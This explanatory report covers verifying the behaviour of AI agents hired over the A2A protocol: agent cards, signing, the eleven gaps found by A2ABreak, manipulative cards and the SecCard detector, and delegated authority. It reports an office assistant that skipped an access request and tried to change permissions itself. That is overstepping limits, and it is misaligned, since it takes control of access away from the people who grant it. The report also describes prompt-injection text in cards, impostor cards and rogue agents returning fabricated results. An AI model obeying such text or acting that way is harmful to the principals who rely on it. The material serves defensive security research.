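# Verifying the behaviour of AI agents that other agents find and hire

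## How does one AI agent hand work to another, and what would need checking?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools with little human direction. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about a contract, while an agent can open the contract, look up the supplier in a database, draft amendments and file them. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

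An agent can also delegate, which means handing a task, and often data and permissions, to another agent. The client agent hands over the task, and the remote agent, which usually belongs to another organisation, receives it. Companies delegate for much the same reasons that they buy outside services. The remote agent may be better at a narrow job, or may have access to records that the client lacks.

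Handing work from one agent to another used to require custom code for every new pair of agents built on different software, according to *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026). Two open standards now replace much of that code. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and exchange tasks, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data.

Both standards specify how to reach the other side and how to format a request, but they don't show that a remote agent can do what it advertises or that it will keep to its instructions once it has the data. Behavioural verification means gathering evidence that an agent does what it should and nothing it should not. It is separate from proving who the agent is. Following a single task from start to finish shows where that evidence would have to come from.

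### The example, and the agent card

Suppose a manufacturer's legal department runs a contract-review agent. The agent needs a plain-language summary of every clause in a long supply agreement before it can compare the terms with company policy. A software vendor that the manufacturer has never dealt with offers an agent that summarises clauses. The contract-review agent is the client agent, the clause summariser is the remote agent, and the manufacturer is the principal.

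The vendor advertises its agent through an agent card, a document in which an A2A agent states its identity, address, skills and login requirements. The card is written in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that programs can read easily. A shortened card for the clause summariser might look like this, with field names from version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*:

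```json
{
  "name": "Clause Summariser",
  "description": "Summarises commercial contracts clause by clause.",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Legal Tools", "url": "..." },
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "...", "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": { "login": { "oauth2SecurityScheme": { } } },
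  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf", "text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "summarise-clauses",
      "name": "Clause summaries",
      "description": "Summarises each clause and flags liability caps.",
      "tags": ["contracts", "legal"],
      "examples": ["Summarise the termination clauses in this agreement."]
    }
  ],
  "signatures": [ ]
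}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` field lists the addresses where the agent accepts work and the message format for each, in the vendor's order of preference. The client takes the first one it can use. `securitySchemes` describes how to log in. The two `Modes` fields list the file types the agent accepts and returns. `version` is the vendor's own version number for the agent, separate from the protocol version. The optional `provider` field gives the organisation behind the agent, and the optional `signatures` field holds digital signatures that let a client detect tampering with the card.

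The `capabilities` field covers protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream updates. Anything about how well the agent reads contracts goes under `skills`, which the specification calls "largely a descriptive concept". Each skill has a name, a description, some keywords and perhaps a few sample requests, all written by the vendor. A client agent choosing between remote agents reads the skills to decide which one gets the work. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, describes the sample requests as closer to product copy than to documentation.

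The standard card has no field for test results, the AI model inside the agent, or what happens to a contract after the summary is done. Vendors could add such fields through A2A's extension mechanism, but they don't have to.

### One task from start to finish

The contract-review agent first has to find the card. It can request the file `/.well-known/agent-card.json` from the vendor's domain, search a registry (a directory that lists agents or tools so that others can find them), or use an address that the legal department's engineers have already entered. A2A does not define a standard registry, according to the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), so the client has to choose which directory to consult. The client also has to match the task to a skill, which in practice means asking an AI model to read the descriptions or writing a fixed routing table.

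The client then logs in. The card may require an API key, an OAuth token (a credential that grants a program limited access for a limited time) or another common scheme. The client gets the credential outside the protocol. The manufacturer might open an account with the vendor, for instance, so its agent may find the vendor's agent in seconds but still have to wait for a human to sign something before hiring it. The remote agent must check the credential on every request, and the client should check the security certificate of the vendor's server, as a web browser does. After login, the vendor may serve a longer card that lists skills or usage limits not shown publicly.

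The contract-review agent now sends a message, which can contain text, files, links to files or structured data. This one contains the contract as a PDF and an instruction to summarise every clause. A copy of the contract is then on somebody else's computers, and no later step in the protocol undoes that.

The remote agent may reply directly to a trivial request. For anything longer, it opens a task, the basic unit of work in A2A, with an identifying number. The task then moves through a set of states defined in the A2A Protocol specification. The table shows how these states apply to the example.

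| State | Meaning | Clause-summarising example |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The contract has arrived and waits its turn |
| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | The agent is splitting the contract into clauses |
| Input required | The task pauses for more information | The PDF contains two versions of one annex, and the agent needs to know which applies |
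| Authorisation required | The task pauses for a credential or an approval | Another annex is in the manufacturer's document store, which the agent cannot open |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | The summaries are ready |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error | The scanned pages are illegible |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | The legal department withdrew the contract |
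| Rejected | The remote agent has declined the task | The contract is in a language that the agent does not handle |

A ninth value, "unspecified", covers a task whose state is unknown. The completed, failed, cancelled and rejected states are final, and the remote agent must refuse further messages to a task in any of them. A follow-up question about clause 14 therefore opens a new task, though the client can attach it to the same conversation and refer back to the old one. When a client requests cancellation, the remote agent tries to stop the task, but the specification does not guarantee that it will succeed.

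The pause for authorisation has the widest consequences. If the summariser needs permission to enter the manufacturer's document store and fetch the missing annex, it sets the task to "authorisation required" and attaches an explanation. The contract-review agent can grant the permission, argue, refuse, or ask a human lawyer. If it is itself working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request to that agent, and so on up the chain. The specification recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that needs it, because sending it through the chain exposes it to every agent on the way. Ghumare notes that the change of state does not itself grant permission, and that a permission given during one pause does not automatically cover later messages on the same task.

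The client can follow the task by asking for its current state at intervals, keeping a connection open to receive updates as they happen, or giving the remote agent a web address for notifications. The choice matters because the basic "send message" call waits by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers that sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job, where the connection is likely to time out before the job finishes.

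When the remote agent finishes the work, it marks the task as completed and delivers an artifact, A2A's term for an output. In the example, the artifact is a file with one summary per clause. The contract-review agent reads the file and continues its own job.

The remote agent sets the state of its own task, so "completed" is the vendor's software reporting its own success, and the protocol provides no independent test of that report. The remote agent also decides which messages stay in the task's history. Under the specification, clients should not rely on messages to deliver critical information, and a client that loses its connection may never receive some updates. A lawyer who later wants to know how the summariser handled clause 14 has, by default, the artifact and whatever messages the vendor's software kept.

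### Opaque execution

The client sees almost nothing of the work between the "submitted" and "completed" states. A2A's designers chose this deliberately. Under their principle of opaque execution, a remote agent need not reveal its reasoning, memory or tools. According to the specification, agents can cooperate without sharing "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

Companies have good reasons to keep their agents' internal workings hidden. Salesforce's *Agent2Agent Protocol*, a guide from one of the project's founding members, gives the commercial reason that agents can work together without exposing proprietary reasoning models or internal architecture. The clause summariser's instructions, its choice of model and its library of legal phrases may be most of what its vendor has to sell. Hiding them also makes engineering easier, because if the client depends only on the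 card, the messages and the task states, the vendor can replace the model or reorganise the software without breaking anybody's connection. The summariser's memory may also hold other customers' contracts, which they would not want the manufacturer to read.

In *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of version 1.0, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) observe that a client has no way to verify what a remote agent does with the task, the credentials it collects or the results it returns. The summariser might pass the contract to a cheaper agent at a third company, or summarise the first forty pages and guess the rest. The client would see the same states in the same order either way.

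Lotfi and colleagues reached this view by turning the text of the specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, which runs from discovery through login and execution to the end of the task. They then searched the model for attacks open to a participant that obeys every rule and switches on every optional safeguard, and found eleven. In one, a rogue agent advertises skills it lacks, receives confidential data and returns fabricated results without causing a protocol error. The analysis shows that an agent can follow A2A perfectly and still commit fraud, but it covers only the specification, so it does not establish how often such attacks happen in practice.

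Opacity is only the default, though, and the parties can agree to more disclosure. The A2A Protocol specification illustrates its extension mechanism with an agent that attaches its sources to a research summary, including the passage supporting each statement. A clause summariser could likewise return the page and line behind every sentence. A customer with enough bargaining power could insist on logs or an inspection. The protocol allows these measures but doesn't require them, so how much a client can see depends on what the vendor offers and what the contract between the two companies requires.

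### How A2A differs from MCP

The contract-review agent also needs the document store, a calendar and a search function, which are not agents. It connects to them through MCP, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP was meant to reduce the number of connectors that developers have to write. If each of ten AI applications needs its own connector to each of twenty tools, developers have to write two hundred connectors. If they all follow one standard, thirty pieces of software are enough, one for each application and one for each tool. An MCP server offers tools (functions that an agent can call), resources (data that it can read) and prompts (reusable templates), and the agent can request the list while it is running.

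Developers often call MCP "vertical", since it links an agent to the tools beneath it, and A2A "horizontal", since it links agents as equals. Tasks commonly use both. In an example from IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, a shop's inventory agent reads stock levels from a database through MCP, and when something runs low, an ordering agent uses A2A to place orders with outside suppliers' agents. In the contract example, the client fetches the agreement from the document store through MCP and sends it to the summariser through A2A. The summariser may then use MCP itself to consult a legal dictionary, a step the client does not see.

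For verification, calling a tool differs from delegating to another agent in how much judgement the caller hands over. An agent that calls a tool chooses the function and its inputs, looks at the result and decides what to do next. If it instead delegates the job of summarising a contract, the agent it hires decides how to divide the contract, which tools to use and when the job is finished.

Lotfi and colleagues distinguish more sharply between tools and agents, describing MCP servers as subordinate tool providers under the full control of the application that uses them. That seems too strong, because another company can host an MCP server, and the client can then see no more of that company's computers than of the summariser's. A tool with a narrow function is still easier to test than an agent with a broad one, because it could reasonably do fewer things.

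### How the protocols came about

In the early 1990s, researchers in a programme sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, designed a common language for software agents called the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body set up in 1996, followed it with FIPA-ACL. Both languages labelled each message with the kind of act it performed, such as asking, informing, requesting or refusing.

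FIPA-ACL defined each type of message by the sender's state of mind. An agent that sent an "inform" message was supposed to believe the statement and intend the receiver to believe it too. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody could test whether an agent obeyed this rule, because an outsider cannot inspect the beliefs of a program that somebody else designed. Checking remote agents today raises the same difficulty.

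A2A avoids the objection because it defines message formats and task states, which an outsider can observe, and does not refer to beliefs. Testers can therefore check whether software follows the protocol's message rules, which is called conformance testing. Ghumare lists tools for this, including the A2A Inspector, which shows any agent's raw messages next to a validation report. Conformance testing does not assess the quality of the work, so a summariser that invents clauses would pass if its messages were well formed.

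Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding members. IBM's competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), merged into A2A in August 2025. According to *Agent protocols*, a guide from the software vendor Tyk, the IBM researcher who had led ACP joined A2A's technical steering committee.

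Version 1.0 of the specification appeared on 12 March 2026 and broke compatibility with the previous version, 0.3. Software development kits caught up at different speeds, with the JavaScript kit taking another four months. On 17 August 2026 the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also looks after MCP. Version 1.0 still appears to be current. *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026), from the integration software company MuleSoft, lists it as the supported version in a release of 2 November 2026.

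More than 150 organisations now support A2A, and its shared governance lets rival companies argue about the rules in one place. But much of what a client would want to know about a stranger's agent is outside the protocol's scope. When Google donated A2A, it named trustworthy agent identity among the subjects for other, complementary standards. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists the project's plans as of April 2026, which include an interoperability specification, work on registries, more testing tools and guidance on security.

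### Five things to check

Before the legal department relies on the summaries, it may want answers to five separate questions. People tend to use the word "trust" for all five, which causes confusion because good evidence on one question can be worthless for another.

The most basic check is who the agent is. The manufacturer wants its contract to reach the vendor's actual summariser, not an impostor with a copied card and a different address. Certificates and signatures are old, well-understood ways to check this. They don't measure the quality of an agent's work, so a bad agent can still pass.

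An agent's authority also needs checking. When the summariser asks the document store for the missing annex, the store has to check whether the request originated with the legal department, and whether the department meant to allow access to this annex, for this task, today. Confirming the summariser's identity does not answer either question. Both are harder to answer if the summariser has hired a third agent to translate the annex and that agent makes the request.

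The agent's ability would also need checking, for example whether it can summarise a supply agreement under German law without dropping the exceptions. The card only asserts this skill in a sentence or two, so evidence would have to come from tests, past work or somebody else who has examined the agent. One danger is overclaiming, which means advertising ability that an agent lacks or reporting work that it did not do. Another is that the vendor tested its agent only on short English contracts and honestly believes the description.

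A capable agent can still misbehave, so the client may also want to know how it behaves during the task. A summariser could produce an excellent summary but keep a copy of the contract to train its next model. It could open files in the document store that are unrelated to the job. It could also obey an instruction that the other party to the contract has hidden in the small print, such as one to describe a harsh penalty clause as standard. The final summary might show no sign of the copying or the unrelated file access, and opaque execution prevents the client from watching the agent work.

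The last thing to check is whether the summaries of the contract are right. The agent's record can't settle this, because even an agent with a good record can miss the liability cap on page 212, and a poor record doesn't rule out getting a simple contract right. The client can check some work easily, for example by running code against a set of tests. A legal summary is harder to check, because the surest way is to read the contract, which is the work the client wanted to avoid.

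These questions also come up at different times. Identity and ability matter most before the client sends anything, authority whenever an agent asks for access, conduct during the work, and correctness once the artifact arrives. By then it may be too late to repair a failure in conduct, since a refund can't undo the leak of a confidential contract.

Vendors and standards bodies sometimes confuse three terms for the answers, which need to be kept distinct. Verification means gathering and checking evidence for a claim, whoever does it. For example, the legal department is doing verification if it gives the summariser twenty old contracts that its lawyers know well and compares the summaries with the lawyers' notes.

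An attestation is a signed statement. In a third-party attestation, an outside evaluator describes an agent's tested abilities or conduct. For example, a laboratory might sign a statement that version 2.3.0 of the summariser caught 94 per cent of the liability caps in a named set of contracts. In a hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about the code it is running. Attestations let one party use checks that another has made. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement's truth depends on how well the signer checked. The laboratory's result is more useful to the manufacturer the more closely the test contracts resemble its own.

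Certification is a certifying body's formal decision that an agent or its operator meets a written standard. It has a scope and an expiry date. The scope needs careful reading, because a certificate for the vendor's handling of confidential documents may cover its offices, staff and servers but not the accuracy of the summaries. If it does cover the agent, it may cover only version 2.3.0, and the vendor may have moved to 2.4.0 the week after.

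## What does an agent card prove about the agent behind it?

Before it sends the contract, the manufacturer's agent has little information about the clause summariser beyond its agent card, which the vendor wrote. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the card since the vendor signed it, but not that the card's claims are true.

### How a vendor signs a card and a client checks it

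A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that can be verified with the public key, so a valid signature shows that somebody holding the private key signed exactly this text.

Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, and either difference would break the signature. The A2A Protocol specification therefore requires both sides to put the card into one standard form before signing or checking it. They sort the fields alphabetically and remove unnecessary white space. They also remove the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and any optional fields that the vendor never set. They keep a field that the vendor deliberately set to "false".

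The vendor's software then writes a short header that names the signing method and the key. It may also give a web address for downloading the public key. The software joins the header to the standardised card, signs the two together and stores the result in the card's `signatures` field. To check the card, the client repeats the preparation on the copy it received, obtains the public key and tests the signature. The test fails if anyone has changed even one character of the address where the summariser accepts work. A card can carry several signatures, so a vendor can move to a new key without cutting off clients that still rely on the old one.

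According to *Card Signing*, documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, somebody who altered or replaced a card could send the client's requests to a different computer, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare describes a variant called shadowing, in which an impostor copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

Signatures offer good protection against all of this when vendors sign their cards and clients check the signatures. But the specification makes signing optional and only recommends checking. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, so a vendor can sign its cards without any client checking them.

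### Whose key is it?

A valid signature shows which key signed the card, but the client still has to find out who owns that key. The specification lets the client fetch the key from the address in the card's own signature header. A client that does only this learns that the card's author controls the key at that address, which would also be true of an impostor who had just made a new key. The `provider` field doesn't establish who owns the key either, because the signer supplies the organisation's name.

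Lotfi and colleagues count this weakness in how clients come to trust signing keys among the eleven gaps they found in A2A. A client can close the gap by keeping its own list of trusted keys, which the specification allows but does not require. Even without a list, the site's security certificate ties a key on the vendor's own website to the vendor's domain name. That is enough if the manufacturer already knows the vendor and its domain. If the vendor is a stranger, the client may learn only that whoever runs the domain published the card. Ghumare makes the same distinction, and leaves the client to decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

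The signature also covers only the card, not the software, so the vendor can replace the AI model inside the summariser without having to change the card or the signature. The header doesn't need a date, so an old card can pass the signature check for as long as its key remains valid.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, point out a related weakness in MCP, which does not require anyone to verify which provider a tool belongs to. An agent connected to several servers can therefore run a tool from the wrong one.

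### What can go wrong when everyone follows the rules

Many of A2A's safeguards are optional, but making them compulsory would not close the eleven gaps that Lotfi and colleagues found. Their analysis already assumes that every party obeys every "must" and "should" and turns on every optional protection, including card signing.

Their tool, A2ABreak, first converts the specification into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the conditions an interaction can be in and the events that move it from one to another. AI models read the text in two passes, one for definitions and one for rules. After merging the results and checking them against the original, the researchers had 929 statements. The 283 that described a state or a change of state produced a rough map with 245 transitions. Removing duplicates left the final 37 states and 76 transitions. People checked the output between stages,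 and one full run cost about $41 in AI model fees.

The tool then searches the map for missing permission checks and for states that an agent can reach by skipping the steps that should come first. A candidate counts as a vulnerability only if it follows a path on the map with every party obeying the rules, it breaks a security goal stated in the specification, and no rule elsewhere in the specification already provides the missing protection.

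Five runs produced 17 candidates, and the tool's own verification step rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. The tool's precision was therefore 73.3 per cent (11 of 15 distinct findings), and about a quarter of its findings were false alarms that its own check had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, working from the specification without a map, proposed nine attacks over two runs, and none passed the same verification.

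The eleven gaps are better read as a minimum, because the precision figure does not show how many the tool missed. Lotfi and colleagues also give an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and completeness, of 84.6 per cent. That score requires completeness of 100 per cent, but they could measure completeness only against candidates the tool itself had proposed. In a test on 14 other protocols with known maps, the method recovered 210 of 297 transitions.

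The table restates the eleven gaps as guarantees that the specification does not provide.

| Stage | Missing guarantee |
|---|---|
| Discovery | An advertised skill is real |
| Discovery | The key that verifies a card belongs to the organisation named on it |
| Starting a task | Only the client that opened a conversation, or somebody it has approved, can use its history |
| During the work | Updates stop when a client loses its access |
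| During the work | An output sent in pieces arrives complete and unaltered |
| During the work | Nothing changes between a permission check and the action it permits |
| During the work | A notification address belongs to the client that supplied it |
| During a pause | A request for extra permission stays within the original task |
| During a pause | An agent further along a chain can tell whose task it is doing |
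| During a pause | Agents that are waiting for each other in a circle eventually stop |
| During a pause | A paused task eventually times out |

Lotfi and colleagues considered two of these gaps the most severe: the lack of ownership over conversations, and the loss of the original principal's identity as a task passes through several agents. They reported both to A2A's maintainers, whose technical steering committee is now working with them on the specification. But the first gap in the table matters most to a client reading a stranger's card.

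### Signed statements about skills

Signing a card protects its skill descriptions from alteration but does not check whether the vendor's claims are true. A summariser that cannot read contracts can still have a card that is well formed, correctly signed and served from the right domain. If the contract-review agent picks this summariser based on its description, it will send out the supply agreement and receive invented summaries.

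The confidential contract has reached somebody with no legitimate use for it, and a lawyer who spots the invented summaries an hour later can't undo that. If nobody spots them, the contract-review agent compares invented terms with company policy and passes its conclusions on, perhaps to another agent.

An agent card doesn't prove that the agent does good work. This is a real gap, but whether it is a flaw in A2A is debatable. The certificate on a shop's website doesn't show whether its shoes are any good, and few people would call that a flaw in the web. A protocol can reasonably leave quality to another organisation. But a person buying shoes can look at reviews, photographs and the returns policy, while a client agent may choose from the card alone, with no human involved. Vendors also have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

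Lotfi and colleagues propose that A2A should support third-party attestations of skills. An outside evaluator would sign a statement linking a skill to the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity. The vendor would attach the statement to that skill on the agent's card. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would have to find a valid statement and check it with a key from its own list of trusted evaluators. The client would not be allowed to use a key address supplied by the card, because a dishonest vendor could invent an evaluator and point to a key the vendor controls.

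In the contract example, a testing laboratory might sign a statement about the `summarise-clauses` skill, valid for six months. The legal department would decide in advance which laboratories it trusts and load their keys into its agent. The agent could then refuse to send contracts to any summariser without a statement from one of those laboratories, however good its description. Vendors could attach these statements through A2A's existing extension mechanism.

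The researchers also tested the logic of the repair with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for counterexamples. With only A2A's present protections in the model, Alloy found a case in which a client delegated to an agent whose skill nobody had vouched for. It found no such case after the researchers added the attestation rule. This is good evidence that the rule closes the gap in theory, but it assumes that evaluators test competently and honestly, which a formal model cannot ensure.

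The proposal states that such an attestation does not guarantee how an agent behaves at run time. The laboratory's signature would mean that the summariser could summarise clauses when the laboratory examined it. The summariser could still keep a copy of the manufacturer's contract, or do careless work on a busy day. As described, the attestation also ties the skill to the agent's identity and key but not to a version of its software. A vendor could replace the model in the second month and continue to show the laboratory's signature until the sixth. Adding the version number would help, although the client would still have to trust the vendor about which version is running.

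### What public agent cards contain

A card's text can be dangerous because it makes false claims or because it influences the AI model that reads it. A client agent usually puts the name, description and skills straight into its model's input, and the model can follow a sentence in that input as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and on an agent card it can take effect before the client has hired an agent.

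Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for such text on the open internet. They requested the standard card file from 36.1 million domains taken from a public web archive and found 310 valid cards, or roughly one for every 116,000 domains.

That count leaves out A2A agents whose cards companies keep in private directories or behind a login, and probably many agents hosted on a subdomain, like the one in the specification's sample card. The researchers' validity check also requires all the mandatory fields of version 1.0, so it may have excluded cards in the older 0.3 format, which put the agent's address in a different field.

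Two people read all 310 cards independently and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the other 10, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. They judged only the text, so "benign" means a card contained nothing manipulative, and the agent behind it could still be useless or dishonest.

The malicious card belonged to an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its description included claims of 94.7 per cent accuracy and unmatched features, and a statement that the agent "should be the top recommendation" for tools of its kind. An AI model choosing between agents might treat that statement as an instruction, although a human would take it for ordinary advertising. Nothing in the card suggested theft. On this evidence, manipulation of public cards was rare in 2026 and looked more like pushy marketing than crime, but a sample of 310 is a weak basis for predicting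 what will happen once there is more money to be made.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used the cards and earlier research to distinguish ten kinds of manipulation. Some aim to influence which agent the client selects, some to misrepresent what the agent does, and some to hide a problem from automated checks. The table also shows how often AI models noticed each kind in a test described below.

| Aim | Kind of manipulation | Best-scoring judge overall | Lowest of nine judges |
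|---|---|---|---|
| Influence selection | Direct instructions to the client's model | 100% | 52% |
| Influence selection | Unsupported superlatives and performance figures | 100% | 17% |
| Influence selection | Instructions aimed at a security checker | 97% | 20% |
| Misrepresent the agent | False or exaggerated skills | 98% | 13% |
| Misrepresent the agent | Skills that are harmless singly but risky together | 98% | 25% |
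| Misrepresent the agent | Skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose | 95% | 18% |
| Hide the problem | Look-alike or invisible characters | 100% | 43% |
| Hide the problem | Large amounts of irrelevant text | 92% | 48% |
| Hide the problem | Misleading web addresses | 93% | 53% |
| Hide the problem | Missing or contradictory fields | 97% | 27% |

### How well software can spot a manipulative card

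The same researchers built SecCard, which examines a card before it reaches the client's model. It first confirms that the mandatory fields are present, then applies fixed rules to find warning signs such as hidden characters, suspicious addresses, and skills that don't match the description. Each sign adds to a score, and SecCard marks the card as suspicious or malicious if the total is high enough. The rules don't use an AI model, so prompt injection doesn't work on them.

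Rules are poor at judging meaning, so SecCard also gives the text to an AI model that acts as a judge. The judge has no tools or memory and runs separately from the client agent, so a card that manipulates it can cause a wrong verdict but cannot give an attacker access to anything. The fixed rules rated the cryptocurrency card only suspicious, while the AI judges detected its attempt to steer the client's choice and rated it malicious.

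To measure the judges, the researchers took 60 benign cards from their collection and planted each of the ten manipulations in a separate copy of each card, which gave them 600 manipulated cards and 60 clean ones. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0 per cent of the manipulated cards (its recall). It wrongly flagged one of the 60 clean cards, a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues got weaker results on the 310 cards as they found them. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were mistaken. When most cards are benign, even a low error rate on them produces a large share of the warnings, and a client that rejected every flagged card would turn away a fair number of honest agents. While so few cards are flagged, it would be more sensible to have a person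 review them.

The results varied widely by judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 cards with planted manipulations but also flagged nearly half of the benign ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrongly flagged only two benign cards but missed almost a third of the manipulated ones. In another test, on 260 cards that an AI model wrote from scratch, the judges' recall ranged from 25.8 to 92.3 per cent.

These scores probably overstate how well the checker works, because the planted manipulations came from the same list of ten kinds that guided SecCard's design, and nobody adjusted them to get past it. The study also measured whether a judge would notice a manipulation, so it does not show how often a real client agent would have been misled by one.

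The 98 per cent figure for false or exaggerated skills has a more basic limit. A judge that sees only text can catch a claim that is implausible or contradicts the rest of the card, but it can't catch a modest, plausible lie. "Summarises each clause and flags liability caps" could appear on the card of an excellent summariser or one that doesn't work. The researchers accept that a correctly signed card can still deceive, and that a benign card may belong to an agent that misbehaves once it starts work. A client could reasonably use both signatures and a checker like SecCard, because they take little effort to use and remove some real dangers, but neither provides evidence of an agent's ability.

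### Do published descriptions match what the software can do?

Researchers can measure how accurate descriptions are only by comparing them with the software, which opaque execution prevents for most remote agents. They can make the comparison for agent skills, which are different from the skills listed on an A2A card. An agent skill is a downloadable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a new kind of job. Anyone can open the folder and read it.

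In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 agent skills from two online marketplaces. They had an AI model read every file in each skill's folder and infer what the skill could do on a user's computer. Half of the skills could run system commands, about a third could read files, and 13 per cent could access passwords or other credentials. The researchers then compared these capabilities with what the skills' developers had declared.

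The format includes an optional list of the tools that a skill uses, but authors filled it in for only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable descriptions. The table shows how accurate those 770 lists were.

| Declared list compared with inferred capabilities | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves something out | 300 | 39% |
| Includes something unneeded | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

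Of the lists, 59 per cent understated what the skill could do and 39 per cent overstated it. Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite, with developers asking for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using anything it has not requested, so developers tend to request too much. The list in an agent skill only sets which tools the agent may use without asking the user first, and does not block the others. If an author leaves out network access, the only consequence is that the agent has to ask before using it.

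Authors also tended to leave out what a cautious user would most want to know about, system commands and network connections, while they over-declared the reading of files. The format does not let them declare access to credentials in a way that software could check. On ClawHub, 88 per cent of the lists understated the skill's reach, against 31 per cent on skillsmp, although ClawHub's authors filled in the list almost twice as often.

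These figures deserve some caution because Pandey and colleagues work mostly at Metano Labs, which makes the scanner they used, and no outsider has checked its output. The "actual" capabilities are an AI model's reading of the files. When the researchers ran the skills in an isolated test environment, they recorded system commands for only about one skill in twelve, though a single short session would use only a small part of what most skills contain. The runs were still consistent with the main result. Of the 91 skills that declared capabilities and used one the list can express, 54 used one that their authors had not declared.

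The study also measured reach, meaning what software can touch, rather than how well it works. An A2A card mostly advertises ability, which a vendor has reason to exaggerate, and has no standard field for reach. So the result shows that authors often leave out what nobody checks, not that vendors understate their agents' abilities. The clause summariser's vendor has just as little reason to mention that its agent stores every contract it reads.

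Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces should have an independent assessor, rather than the author, write each profile from the files and sign it for one exact version. They did not build or test this scheme. It resembles the skill attestations that Lotfi and colleagues propose, with the advantage that the signed profile stops applying as soon as the files change. It would be harder to apply to the clause summariser, which runs on its vendor's computers. An assessor would need the vendor's permission to look inside, or would have to judge the agent by giving it work.

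## Can authority be traced along a chain of agents?

Suppose the clause summariser hires a third company's agent to translate an annex written in Italian, and that agent asks the manufacturer's document store for permission to open the annex. The chain began with one of the manufacturer's lawyers, but the store receives the request from a program that nobody at the manufacturer has heard of.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example through a password or a signing key. Authorisation decides what that party may do, such as read one file. Delegated authority is permission that one party gives another to act on its behalf. Checking it requires knowing who granted the permission, who is using it and what it covers.

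The quickest way to delegate to an agent is to give it a user's login, and people commonly do this, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agent can then do everything its user can, and the logs don't show which of them acted. In a 2026 Help Net Security interview, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of the software company KloudStax recommends giving the agent its own identity and attaching the user's identity to each request. The agent can then do only what both it and the user are allowed to do. For example, an agent that is only allowed to read contracts can't edit them, even if the lawyer using it is allowed to.

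Limits like this matter even when nobody is attacking. The Biometric Update opinion article *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permissions itself. The article warns against giving such an assistant an administrator's login, because a persuasive user or a document with hidden instructions could then cause a real change. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its privileges for the wrong party.

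### What each party can see

A2A authenticates each connection separately, and its messages don't carry the user's identity. Lotfi and colleagues consider a chain in which a user gives a task to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. A logs in to B as itself, so B can identify only A, and C can identify only B.

In the contract example, A is the contract-review agent, B is the summariser and C is the translator. The translator pauses its task with the state "authorisation required". The summariser passes the request back to the contract-review agent, which passes it to the lawyer. The lawyer then gets a credential from the manufacturer's login service and sends it down the chain.

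| Party | Whom it deals with | What A2A does not tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | The contract-review agent, which appears to be asking | Which agent really asked, and how many are in between |
| Contract-review agent | The summariser | Whether the request began with the summariser or further along |
| Login service | Whoever requests the credential | Who started the chain, and which agent will use the credential |
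| Translator | The summariser | Whose task it is working on |

The lawyer therefore can't distinguish a real request from one made up by a dishonest summariser. Even if the request is real, the summariser can keep the credential it passes along and reuse it later. A2A recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, but nothing in the request identifies that agent.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that every such request should carry a signed record of the original principal and the agents in the chain, and that credentials should work only for their intended holder. They modelled the problem in TLA+, a language for describing a system precisely enough for software to search its possible states. The search found a failure with A2A's existing protections, but none after they added the record. This supports the design's logic, but every company in the chain would have to implement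 it.

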